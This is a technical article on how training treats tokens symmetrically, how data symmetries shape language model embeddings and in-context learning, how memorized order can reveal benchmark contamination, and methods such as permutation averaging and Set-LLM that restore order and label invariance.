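An untrained network has no systematic preference among tokens, so a preference that recurs in every training run probably comes from the data. This conclusion depends on training treating all tokens alike. If the letters A and B were swapped throughout the training text, training again would on average produce the same model with A and B swapped.

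### Why training treats tokens alike

Let D be the training text and g a permutation of the vocabulary, so that g·D is the same text with every token renamed. Let T(D) be the trained model. It is random, because it depends on the initial weights and on the order in which training goes through the text. The learning procedure is equivariant if

T(g·D) has the same distribution as g·T(D)

In other words, renaming the tokens before training gives the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as renaming them afterwards.

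To see why this holds, suppose we rename the tokens in the text and rearrange the rows of the initial embedding and output matrices to match. The network makes the same predictions under the new names, so its loss is the same, and each token's row gets the gradient it would have had under its old name. The optimizer applies one rule to all rows, so every later step preserves this correspondence. The rearranged starting point is also exactly as likely as the original, because the initial rows are independent draws from one distribution.

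In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) define this property for a classifier's output labels. They note that it holds for common optimizers, including Adam and gradient descent with momentum, if the final layer's initial weights are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Treating all labels alike causes errors, and Huang and Li calculate a minimum error rate for networks that learn to add numbers modulo p. A person who knows what the numerals mean could do this without examples, but the network treats the possible answers, 0 to p − 1, as p arbitrary names. If K of them never occur in the training examples, an equivariant learner cannot determine which of the K names belongs to which sum, so its expected error rate is at least (K − 1)/p. With p = 100 and 100 random examples, about 37 answers never occur, and the error rate is at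 least 36% on average.

Suppose the training text is symmetric between A and B, so that exchanging them leaves the collection of documents unchanged. Then T(D) and g·T(D) have the same distribution. On a prompt that treats the two letters alike, the log odds of A against B are as likely to be +2 as −2. A single run may still favour A because of its random seed. But the chance that ten independent runs all favour the same letter is only 1 in 512, so such a result would be good evidence of an asymmetry in the text.

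Training also tends to shrink these accidents. For every prompt that occurs in the data, a single prediction minimizes log loss, and that prediction is symmetric if the data are. A preference that comes from the seed is more likely to persist on prompts unlike anything in the training text, where training never corrects it.

The argument applies to tokens rather than words. No permutation of the vocabulary exchanges two surnames with different numbers of tokens, so a preference between them could come from how the tokenizer splits them. The argument also fails if developers copy some of the embeddings from an older model. But neither exception looks like a good explanation for a favourite number such as 42.

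### Weekdays and interchangeable options

Symmetric data can also produce a symmetric arrangement of the trained weights. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves this for a simplified problem that keeps only the model's last layer.

Take a small set of m candidate tokens and n contexts in which one of them comes next. The matrix W has a row for each token, and H has a column for each context. Their product WH contains the logits, and exponentiating and rescaling each column gives the predicted probabilities. A target matrix Y records how often each token follows each context. The problem is to choose W and H to minimize the log loss, with a cap on the sum of squared entries in each matrix. In a real model the earlier layers compute H, but here H is free, as if those layers could produce any vector.

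Suppose a project that starts on Monday finishes on Tuesday in 50% of documents, on Wednesday in 30% and on Thursday in 20%. If the same percentages hold for every other starting day, with the finishing days shifted to match, the data have a cyclic symmetry. Du and colleagues prove that every optimal solution has the same symmetry. The logit for Thursday after a Monday start equals the logit for Friday after a Tuesday start, and the dot product of two weekdays' vectors depends only on how many days apart they are. A matrix with this pattern, in which each column is the previous one shifted down one place, is called *circulant*. Because the week wraps around, its 21 pairs of different days are only one, two or three days apart, so their dot products take at most three values.

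The proof undoes the shift in each column of logits, so that all seven columns have the same target, and then replaces each column with the average of the seven. This never raises the loss, because log loss is convex in the logits. For example, suppose red follows one context 80% of the time and blue follows another 80% of the time. A model that gives the likelier colour log odds of 1 in the first context and 2 in the second has an average loss of 0.520, while log odds of 1.5 in both contexts give 0.501. Averaging doesn't require larger matrices either, so the symmetric solution always fits within the caps. The proof also assumes that an optimal solution reaches both caps, which rules out the remaining asymmetric candidates.

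Other sets of tokens are fully interchangeable, meaning that every permutation of the target probabilities occurs equally often across the contexts. One token can still be much more likely than the others in a single context. "He barks and wags his tail. My pet is a" makes "dog" likely, but similar sentences about purring and hopping make "cat" and "rabbit" likely, so the animals have the same statistics across the whole collection. For such data, the optimal token vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Three vectors lie 120° apart in a plane, and in general the cosine between any two of m vectors is −1/(m − 1).

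The theorem applies only when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the set has tokens. Seven weekdays easily meet this condition, but a whole vocabulary does not, because it is far larger than the width of the network. The theorem also describes only the best solution of the simplified problem, not how training proceeds in a real network.

Du and colleagues looked for these patterns in open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. They checked whether the output vectors of five kitchen utensils were equally spaced and whether those of the weekdays followed a circulant pattern, and report that the models show the predicted symmetries. They also used prompts about mixing colours, where contexts with the same answer should have similar vectors. The larger instruction-tuned models broadly matched this prediction. GPT2-XL, a much older model, deviated more and was also worse at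 naming the right colour.

However, equal spacing is weak evidence that the model learned a symmetry from data. The researchers subtract each set's average vector before comparing the vectors in it. Five independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so subtracting their average makes every cosine close to −1/4, the value the theorem predicts for five interchangeable tokens. An untrained model would therefore pass the test. The random pattern is also circulant. For weekdays, better evidence would be that neighbouring days have more similar vectors than distant ones, which is not true of random vectors.

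### Months and years

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain such patterns by how often words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on how many months apart they are. They prove that this pattern makes simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrences alone, arrange the months in a loop.

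Along each main axis of variation, the months' positions follow a sine or cosine wave around the year. If the association between months falls off exponentially with distance, a wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to

1/√(1 + (πσn)²)

where σ is the distance over which the association decays, in units of half a year. Slow waves therefore dominate. For σ = 1, the waves with one cycle account for 3.7 times as much variance as those with two, so a plot of the two largest axes shows a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, and the theory places them on an open curve with ripples. Both shapes also appear in the internal states of a large language model, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

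Karkada and colleagues removed the most direct evidence for the circle by deleting all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary. When they computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. This is because how often other words occur near each month also depends on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August".

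Suppose that every text has a hidden time of year and that words occur independently given that time. Suppose also that each seasonal word is 50% more common than usual at its peak and 50% less common half a year away, with a cosine curve in between. Two words with the same peak then co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5% less often. The co-occurrence rate relative to chance depends only on the distance between the peaks. The hidden season plays the same role as the hidden frequency in de Finetti's theorem, and a model can infer it from any seasonal word. The deletion affected 144 of the 625 million pairs, so most of this evidence remained. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

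This experiment involved only word embeddings. Nobody retrained a language model on text without sentences that mention two months, so the claim that a language model's representation of months would be equally robust is an inference.

### Symmetric vectors, lopsided predictions

Neither study shows that a model's predictions are symmetric. The log odds of A against B are (w_A − w_B)·h, which depends on the context's vector h as well as the two token vectors. A model with perfectly spaced label vectors would still answer A every time if h always pointed towards w_A. The theorem for interchangeable tokens rules this out across its balanced collection of contexts, but a multiple-choice question in a new format may not belong to that collection.

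The geometry can also hide differences in frequency. Karkada and colleagues measure co-occurrence relative to the frequencies of the two words, so a month that writers mention twice as often as its neighbours can still have a regular place on the circle. A model asked to name a month at random could nevertheless favour that month.

A cyclic symmetry is also much weaker than free relabelling. It allows shifting every month forward by one, but not swapping March and October while leaving the other months in place. Even the weekday symmetry is only approximate in real text, since few projects finish on a Sunday.

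### A list with a usual order

The best predictor reproduces asymmetries in the data as faithfully as symmetries. Suppose many documents list three items, a, b and c. In 40% of them the order is abc, and in the other 60% the writer has shuffled the items at random. The shuffled documents contribute 0.1 to each of the six possible orders, so abc has probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and every other order has probability 0.1. Average log loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly these probabilities. It is then 1.50 nats per list, compared with 1.79 for a model that gives all six orders the same probability.

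A tester who used only prompts beginning with b or c would miss this asymmetry. A list that begins with b or c must be a shuffled one, so the two remaining items are equally likely to come next. The asymmetry appears in the first item, which is a with probability 0.6, and in the item after a, which is b with probability 5/6 because two-thirds of the lists that begin with a come from documents with the usual order.

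When each item in a list occurs once, swapping two names gives the same string as swapping their positions. The habit of writing abc in that order therefore breaks both reordering symmetry and relabelling symmetry.

The asymmetry is much harder to remove by shuffling when the list is long. If writers shuffle 99% of three-item lists, the usual order, abc, is only 6% more probable than any other order. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so if writers shuffle 99% of ten-item lists, the usual order is still about 37,000 times as probable as any other.

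Preferring the familiar order abc improves a model's predictions when the task is to continue ordinary text. The preference is a fault when the prompt says the order is random and the user wants the model to treat it as random. Even then, the training text may reinforce the preference, because people who write "in no particular order" often use the familiar order anyway.

### Memorized order as a sign of contamination

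Benchmarks are files of test questions, often in an arbitrary order. A model that saw such a file during training may have memorized the order, which gives researchers a way to detect *contamination*, the presence of test questions in training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues introduced this test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). It compares the probability a model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to random shuffles of the same questions. If the order is arbitrary and the model never saw it, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles.

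The test requires the benchmark to be exchangeable, but the model need not be. A model might assign much higher probability to orders that put short questions before long ones. But if the published order was random, it is no more likely than any shuffle to have that pattern, and the false alarm rate is still 1%. The guarantee fails if the benchmark's questions were sorted by date or difficulty, because a model could then assign higher probability to the published order without having seen it.

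Oren and colleagues planted test sets in a model's training data to check the method. It worked for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, for test sets of only 1,000 examples and for sets that appeared only a few times. When they audited five public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination. However, the method can't detect test questions that were in a different order or scattered over many web pages in the training data, so a negative result doesn't rule out contamination.

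*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to single multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options. Four options have only 24 orders, so the published order would rank first for about 42 of 1,000 questions by chance. It would rank first more often if the options were numbers listed from smallest to largest, because a model can learn that pattern from other tests. The model's preference would then reflect how people usually order options, not whether it had seen these questions.

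### A finite list of urns

Training data can break the symmetry under relabelling while leaving exchangeability intact, as with the 12-colour urns that Aswadi and colleagues used. They drew the mix of colours from a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distributions to more than two outcomes. They used the flat version, which gives every mix the same density. This prior treats all colours alike, and its predictions follow Carnap's rule with λ = 12.

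But the researchers did not draw a new urn for each training string. They drew M urns from the flat prior once and generated every string from one of these. The probability of a string is then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(x₁) · pₘ(x₂) · … · pₘ(xₙ)

where pₘ(x) is the share of colour x in urn m. The factors can be in any order, so the strings are exchangeable however short the list is. Relabelling the colours changes the probability, though, unless the list also contains the relabelled urns. Shalizi's two coins, with 75% and 25% heads, meet this condition because they are mirror images. An urn with 12 different shares would need about 479 million companions.

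A list of two urns, one with 75% red balls and the other with 60%, shows how much this can distort predictions. The remaining balls are blue. Each ordering of two reds and a blue has probability 0.142, while each ordering of two blues and a red has probability 0.071. After ten blue balls in a row, the best predictor still gives red a 60% chance, because no urn on the list has a smaller share of red. A flat prior would give it 8%. This predictor passes the shuffling test, the comparison of whole sequences and the martingale test, but exchanging the two colours in the prompt reveals the problem.

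A longer list of urns is more balanced. Across M urns from the flat prior with 12 colours, the average share of a given colour has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for M = 8, 1.4 points for M = 32 and 0.1 points for M = 4,096. Training is still equivariant, because relabelling the colours in all M urns would relabel the trained model in the same way. The imbalance comes from the particular urns drawn, even though the process that drew them treats the colours alike.

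### How many tasks are enough

A network trained on M urns could learn either the list of urns or the flat prior they were drawn from. The list gives the lowest training loss for any M. But in experiments with linear regression, Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that transformers stop predicting from the list of training tasks once there are enough of them. Their predictions are then close to those of the general prior, which also work for new tasks. The number of tasks at which this happens is the *task-diversity threshold*.

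One example is the shift that Aswadi and colleagues found in their urn posteriors using predictive Monte Carlo. With 8 urns, the network's prior matched the list, but as the number of urns, M, increased, its posterior moved towards the one based on the flat prior. The posterior is more informative than the prior here because a long list of random urns looks much like the flat prior before any data arrive. After a few draws, the two differ because only the flat prior allows mixes that resemble the observed frequencies but match none of the M urns on the list.

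Training on more tasks can make a model better at new tasks but worse at familiar ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while holding the number of training prompts at 1.2 million. More tasks narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks for both types of learner in the study. The kernel learner, which uses fixed features, lost accuracy on the training tasks as it improved on new ones. For the learner that adapts its features, the main effect was better performance on new tasks.

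### Generalizing first, memorizing later

Longer training can undo a symmetry the network has learned. With 32 urns, the network's posterior first came close to the posterior based on the flat prior, then moved to the one based on the list. Aswadi and colleagues found this *transient generalization* in all three of their task families.

| Task | Numbers of tasks tried | Transient generalization reported at |
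|---|---|---|
| Urns with 12 colours | 1 to 4,096 | 32 |
| Linear regression | 1 to 65,536 | 32 |
| Markov chains with 10 states | 4 to 2,048 | 8 |

They trained each network with a single random seed, so the numbers in the last column show only roughly where the effect occurs.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer an explanation based on the circuits inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers on K ten-state Markov chains, drawn from a prior that treats the states alike. Early in training, the networks predict from how often each state has occurred in the prompt and ignore transitions. If K is below a first threshold, the network then goes straight to memorizing the chains. Above that threshold, it abruptly learns to generalize. It later switches to memorizing if K is below a second threshold; otherwise, generalization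 appears to last indefinitely.

The generalizing circuit is an *induction head*. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and predicts whatever tended to follow them. It treats every state the same way, so renaming the states should change its predictions only by the same renaming. The memorizing circuit instead identifies which of the K chains produced the prompt, then retrieves that chain's transition probabilities from the weights. Those probabilities are tied to particular states, so renaming the states can lead the circuit to the wrong chain or to none that fits.

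According to Gibson and colleagues, the first threshold results from a race between the two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form for any K above this threshold. The second seems to be a storage limit, beyond which the network can't reliably encode and retrieve individual chains. Between the two thresholds, the generalizing phase lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ makes the phase about four times as long.

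The memorizing network predicts better from short prompts when the data come from a training chain, because identifying one of K known chains takes fewer observations than estimating an unknown chain from scratch. The broken symmetry therefore helps if deployment involves only the training chains, but it causes errors if new chains appear.

The switch is not visible in the training loss. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of tasks. The loss on new tasks also falls steadily with 100 tasks, but with 10 tasks it rises as the model memorizes. A developer who monitors only the training loss could therefore keep training past the point where the model was most symmetric.

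These studies measure generalization by comparing networks with reference predictors or by testing them on new tasks. The loss of relabelling symmetry is inferred from the results, since the general predictors have the symmetry and a short random list almost never does. Researchers could check it directly with few resources by saving the network at regular intervals during training, swapping two colours throughout a set of prompts, and recording at each point whether the colours also swap in the predictions.

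## Restoring a symmetry in language and sequence models

There are three ways to restore a broken symmetry. Users can average a model's predictions over several orderings or relabellings, which works on any model but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. Developers can train a model to treat different orderings or relabellings alike, which requires no extra computation from users but doesn't guarantee the symmetry. They can also build a network whose output cannot depend on the ordering or labelling, which guarantees the symmetry exactly but usually requires retraining.

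### Permutation averaging

*Permutation averaging* runs a model on several orderings or relabellings of an input and averages the predictions, after undoing any relabelling. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after observations x, and let πᵢx be the same observations in the i-th order. The average over k orders is

q̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ q(y | πᵢx)

This average cannot have a higher expected loss than a single run, provided that the loss is convex and the observations are exchangeable. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Log loss and squared error both qualify. Jensen's inequality then gives, for every x and y,

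−log q̄(y | x) ≤ (1/k) Σᵢ [−log q(y | πᵢx)]

If reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution with the answer unchanged, every term on the right has the same expectation over the data, which is the model's ordinary expected loss. The expected value of the left side is therefore at most that loss. The proof requires choosing the orders without looking at the data. It also works for relabellings that leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

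Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in another. The two log losses average 0.399, while the averaged prediction of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.357.

The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not convex. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 in three orders. A single run is right two times out of three, but the average probability is 0.37, so averaging always picks the wrong answer. A majority vote would be right here, but it fails on any question that the model gets wrong in most orders. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a majority vote over all the orders they tested, for three models that read images and text. Compared with single runs, average accuracy over eight tests rose by almost a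 point for one model and fell by about a quarter of a point and half a point for the other two.

### How many orderings to use

If k orderings are drawn independently at random, the standard deviation of their average prediction is 1/√k times that of a single prediction. GPT-4o-mini's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.10 across orderings of 20 coin tosses. Averaging would reduce this to 0.05 with 4 orderings, 0.025 with 16 and 0.01 with 100.

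Averaging brings the prediction closer to the model's mean over all orderings, but that mean can be wrong. If it is 8 percentage points too high, averaging a thousand runs won't correct the error.

For multiple-choice questions, a few well-chosen orderings work better than random ones. Suppose the log probability of each option is a score for its content plus a bonus for its slot, minus a constant shared by all the options. If the K options rotate through all K slots, each option gets each bonus once, so averaging its log probabilities across the rotations cancels the bonuses exactly. As with averaging probabilities, the resulting log loss is at most the average of the separate losses. Before rescaling, the loss equals that average, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one can only raise them.

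Real order effects are more complicated than a bonus for each slot. Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four rotations of the options, then did the same for four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages still favoured different options on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. In all eight settings where the model was clearly better than guessing, averaging log probabilities left fewer disagreements than averaging probabilities or voting, though the three methods were about equally accurate.

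### More orderings or more precise weights

The computing resources used for extra orderings could instead go toward storing the model's weights more precisely. Khan and colleagues compared the two options in November 2026 by how many bytes of weights the computer reads per question. One run with 16-bit weights counts as 1, and K runs with b-bit weights count as K(b + 0.25)/16, where the 0.25 accounts for the scale factors stored with rounded weights. The table shows accuracy in percent over four benchmarks.

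| Weights | Orderings | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4 | 67.4 |
| 6-bit | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| 6-bit | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| 6-bit | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9 | 72.0 |
| 4-bit | 1 | 0.27 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8 | 66.8 |
| 3-bit | 4 | 0.81 | 26.0 | 28.0 |

Averaging over two orderings with 6-bit weights used fewer resources than running one ordering with 16-bit weights, and was more accurate. Averaging explains only part of this advantage, because the 6-bit models also did better with a single ordering, for unknown reasons. Four orderings with 4-bit weights used more resources than two with 6-bit weights and were less accurate. With 3-bit weights, the models did about as well as guessing, and averaging could not restore the accuracy lost to rounding. Khan and colleagues recommend using 6-bit weights and putting any remaining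 resources into averaging over up to four orderings.

Averaging also brought confidence closer to accuracy. For Qwen3-0.6B with 16-bit weights, the typical gap between them fell from 18 percentage points with one ordering to 3 with four orderings.

The exact trade-off is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Both models are very small, and Khan and colleagues simulated the simplest rounding method, while better methods lose less at 3 and 4 bits. Their measure of how much weight data is read also assumes that the orderings run one after another. A computer that processes four orderings together reads the weights only once, so the extra three add nothing to this measure.

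### The exchangeability gap

Before paying for a repair, it helps to know how much of a model's error comes from order. Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*, split the error into two parts. Let q be the model's distribution over whole sequences, p the true distribution, which must be exchangeable, and q̂ the average of q over all orderings of each sequence. Then

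D(q‖p) = D(q̂‖p) + D(q‖q̂)

Here D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over sequences drawn from q. The first term on the right is the error that would remain after perfect averaging. The second is the *exchangeability gap*, which Mortimer and colleagues call the "KL gap". It is zero only if the model is exchangeable.

In the proof, subtracting D(q‖q̂) from D(q‖p) leaves the average of log(q̂/p) over sequences drawn from q. This log ratio is the same for every ordering of a sequence, so shuffling each sequence doesn't change the average. Shuffled draws from q are draws from q̂, so the average equals D(q̂‖p).

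Two rules from earlier sections show how much the split can differ. The example uses strings of three binary digits, with the flat Beta(1,1) prior as the truth.

| Rule | Total error | Error left after averaging | Exchangeability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), sharpened to a temperature of 0.5 | 0.1017 | 0.1002 | 0.0015 |
| Each digit repeats the last with probability 3/4 | 0.0491 | 0.0078 | 0.0413 |

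Removing all order effects would eliminate 84% of the repeating rule's error but only about 1% of the sharpened rule's. The sharpened rule's main problem is overconfidence, which requires a different fix.

The split applies to D(q‖p), an expectation over the model's own sequences, whereas log loss on real data corresponds to D(p‖q), an expectation over true ones. By Jensen's inequality, averaging q over the symmetry can't raise D(p‖q) either, but the reduction generally doesn't equal the gap.

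Mortimer and colleagues used the gap to compare two networks that predict points on a curve from points already observed. One had a causal mask, and the other ignored the order of the observed points by design. Each network started with 20 points and received 40 more, one at a time. Their gaps were similar, so ignoring past order did not bring the second network noticeably closer to exchangeability. The sharpened rule also ignores past order without being exchangeable.

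Removing the mask also increases the computation needed to update on a new observation. A masked network can reuse its earlier calculations, so the computation per update grows in proportion to the number of observations. The unmasked network has to process all the observations again, so the computation grows with the square of their number.

A small gap alone does not show that a model is good, because a model that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the data, has a gap of zero. Mortimer and colleagues therefore report the gap together with the model's loss.

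### Training for symmetry

In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) explored three ways to make a transformer exchangeable: shuffling the training data, adding a penalty to the loss, and changing the causal mask. In their preliminary experiments, changing the mask worked best. It made the model's inferences about a hidden quantity much more accurate, with 41 times fewer parameters than the comparison model.

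Shuffling presents each training set in a new random order each time, which makes the training data exchangeable by construction. The trained network is still only approximately exchangeable, but it can come very close on familiar prompts, as the small coin-tossing networks did despite their position encodings.

A *consistency penalty* compares the model's predictions under two orders of the same data:

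loss = −log q(y | x) + c · D(q(· | x) ‖ q(· | πx))

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and each training example needs at least two runs. In principle, the penalty doesn't reduce predictive accuracy when the data are exchangeable, because the best predictor already has a penalty of zero. But a predictor that ignores the data also has a penalty of zero, so if c is large, a network with limited capacity may reduce its penalty by relying less on the examples. Developers therefore have to check its log loss as well as its consistency.

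A developer can pursue the same aim with reinforcement learning by sampling answers to a question under several orders and rewarding the model only if all of them are correct. If a model is right 80% of the time under each of four orders, and its errors are independent across orders, it receives this reward on 41% of attempts. Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, because a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would receive the full reward. Cheng and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that fine-tuning and permutation-aware training objectives can improve consistency across orders.

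*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher's predictions are averages over 24 orderings, the student can learn to approximate those averages. The developer runs the teacher 24 times for each training question, and users then run the student only once for each prediction. The student's predictions can still vary with order, so it needs the same tests as any other model.

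### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, change a pretrained language model so that the order of the answer options cannot affect its output. There are four changes:

1. Remove the position encodings.
2. Replace the causal mask with one that lets all the tokens in the prompt attend to one another.
3. Add new positions, with every option starting from the same number.
4. Prevent the tokens in one option from attending to the tokens in another.

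The first two changes remove all information about order, including the order of words within the question. The third restores word order. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, the first token of every option has position 6 and the second has position 7. Any text after the options continues from a higher number.

The fourth change keeps the network from mixing up words from different statements. Suppose the set contains the statements "Paris is great" and "London is awful". With only the first three changes, "great" and "awful" have the same position and attend to the same tokens, so the network can't distinguish this set from "Paris is awful" and "London is great". With the fourth change, "great" attends to "Paris" but not to "London".

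Reordering the options now leaves every token with the same position and the same set of tokens to attend to, so the output does not change. The table shows accuracy in percent for versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned each version on this benchmark. The last column counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

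| Version | Average over orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Change 1 | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Changes 1 and 2 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Changes 1 to 3 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| All four changes | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| All four, with extra training on general instructions | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The first change alone leaves a large order effect, because a causal mask also carries information about order. The extra training helped the ordinary model much less, raising its two scores to 56.3% and 26.9%.

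Egressy and Stühmer repeated the comparison with five base models and four benchmarks. Averaged over orders, Set-LLM was more accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned model in 18 of 20 cases. It also beat a majority vote in 16 of 20, even though the vote needed up to 24 runs per question and Set-LLM needed one. The largest base model had 8 billion parameters. All the tests were multiple-choice, so the effect on open-ended writing is unknown. Set-LLM also requires someone to mark which parts of each prompt form a set.

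The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Egressy and Stühmer therefore evaluated their models with 32-bit numbers and found no inconsistencies. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect with a similar design on 75 four-option questions. The LLaVA model gave the same answer in all 24 orders of the options on 93% of the questions with 16-bit numbers and on 100% with 32-bit numbers. Fixing the order of the additions also gave 100% with 16-bit numbers.

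### Recovering lost skill

Changing a pretrained model's positions and mask disrupts the computations it learned with the old ones. Cheng and colleagues gave their three image-and-text models shared positions and blocked attention between the items in a set, at first without retraining. Consistency improved in all 24 combinations of model and test, but average accuracy fell in 18 of them.

Repairing only one of the two components can make a model less consistent than repairing neither. The original LLaVA model gave the same answer for every order of the options on 49% of the 75 questions. Cheng and colleagues then made the positions, the mask or both depend on the content of the options instead of their order in the prompt. Consistency fell to 20% when they changed only the positions and to 27% when they changed only the mask, but rose to 96% when they changed both.

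Blocking attention is also harmful when the items need to be read together. In one test, the image and the question about it could appear in either order. Blocking attention between them lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL on the A-OKVQA benchmark from 79% to 56%. Allowing attention in both directions while keeping the shared positions raised it to 80%.

To recover the remaining losses, Cheng and colleagues distilled the original model, which read each question in its original order, into the altered model. They trained only small additions to the attention layers, on about 1,600 questions. The table gives averages, in percent, over all 24 combinations, with two-way attention between images and questions.

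| Version | Average accuracy | Correct in every order | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 53.3 | 73.2 |
| Altered, no training | 63.3 | 62.5 | 97.4 |
| Altered and distilled | 66.2 | 65.6 | 98.2 |

Some losses were much larger than average. When the image and the question could come in either order, LLaVA's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 54% to 36%, and distillation restored it only to 48%. Overall, the distilled versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 beat majority voting by about 5 and 4 points, while the distilled LLaVA did half a point worse. The distilled models needed one run per question, while voting needed 2 to 24.

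### Parallel streams for interchangeable names

Reordering repairs don't make names interchangeable. Işık and Li designed a transformer that does, using a separate copy of the input, or *stream*, for each interchangeable symbol. In the stream for p, one special token replaces p and another replaces every other symbol. The formula "p and not q" becomes:

- in the stream for p: "this and not other"
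- in the stream for q: "other and not this"

The network processes every stream with the same weights. Renaming p and q only changes which stream comes first, so it can't change the calculations within a stream.

With three symbols, the stream for p no longer distinguishes q from r, since both become "other". The network therefore also combines the streams by averaging them, except at each symbol's positions, where it uses the representation from that symbol's own stream. Every stream can attend to this combined representation. At the output, the score for p comes from p's stream, while scores for ordinary tokens such as "and" are averages over all the streams. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network is exactly equivariant under renaming.

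Işık and Li tested the design on finding values that make a logical formula true. To see whether the models relied on symbol names, they used training data in which the symbols in the answers always first appeared in the same order. A standard transformer trained on this data solved 42% of ordinary test formulas, while the new design solved 98%. With ordinary training data, the standard transformer solved 96%.

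A model can give correct answers without being exactly equivariant. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, solved 99.7% of the formulas, but renaming five symbols nearly always changed which solution it gave.

The computation needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of streams. Averaging over every renaming would take far more computation, since five symbols would require 120 runs instead of five streams. But a program with hundreds of variables would still need hundreds of streams. The network also can't output a new variable name, because a symbol that isn't in the input has no stream.

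An existing model can be converted by using one symbol's embedding as "this" and another's as "other", then fine-tuning the model. On formulas with up to five symbols, the conversion lowered accuracy from 96% to 91% after five passes through the training data. The converted model could also handle ten symbols, which the original could not, but its accuracy there was only 69%.

### Random label embeddings

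Another approach, which takes less computation, is to give labels random identities. In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) trained a transformer to classify new examples from a few labelled ones. For each task, a program randomly assigns each class a different vector from the network's large dictionary of learned label vectors, then reverses the assignment to read the network's answer. No class is permanently tied to one vector, so the network can't learn a fixed preference for "class 1".

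This gives symmetry on average over the random assignments. If every assignment is equally likely, relabelling the classes first does not change the distribution of predictions. A single assignment can still favour one class, because the learned vectors are not identical. Işık and Li make the same criticism of random embeddings for logical symbols, because different random seeds can give different answers to equivalent inputs. Averaging over k assignments reduces this variation by a factor of √k but requires k runs.

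Random assignment also trains the whole dictionary, even if each task uses only a few of its vectors. Woerner and colleagues trained their model on tasks with at most five classes and tested it on tasks with up to 100. It was more accurate than the alternatives up to 70 classes. With more classes than that, simpler methods that use a fixed image encoder did better.

Users of an ordinary language model can use the same idea by randomly assigning letters to the options, separately for each question. This requires no extra model calls and prevents a bias toward A from systematically favouring one kind of answer, although the bias can still change the model's answers to individual questions.

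### When repairs do harm

Averaging over orderings can make predictions worse if the order carries information. In the earlier example, where each digit repeats the previous one with probability 3/4, the correct probability of a 1 after 110 is 1/4. Averaging over the three orderings of these digits gives 7/12, because the other two end in a 1. Over all three-digit strings, averaging raises the expected log loss for the fourth digit from 0.562 to 0.620. Wakayama and Suzuki note that the best predictor can depend on order when the examples in a prompt depend on one another, and that matching it may require unequal attention to the examples. Averaging only over orderings that the task permits, such as those that exchange men with men and women with women, avoids this problem.

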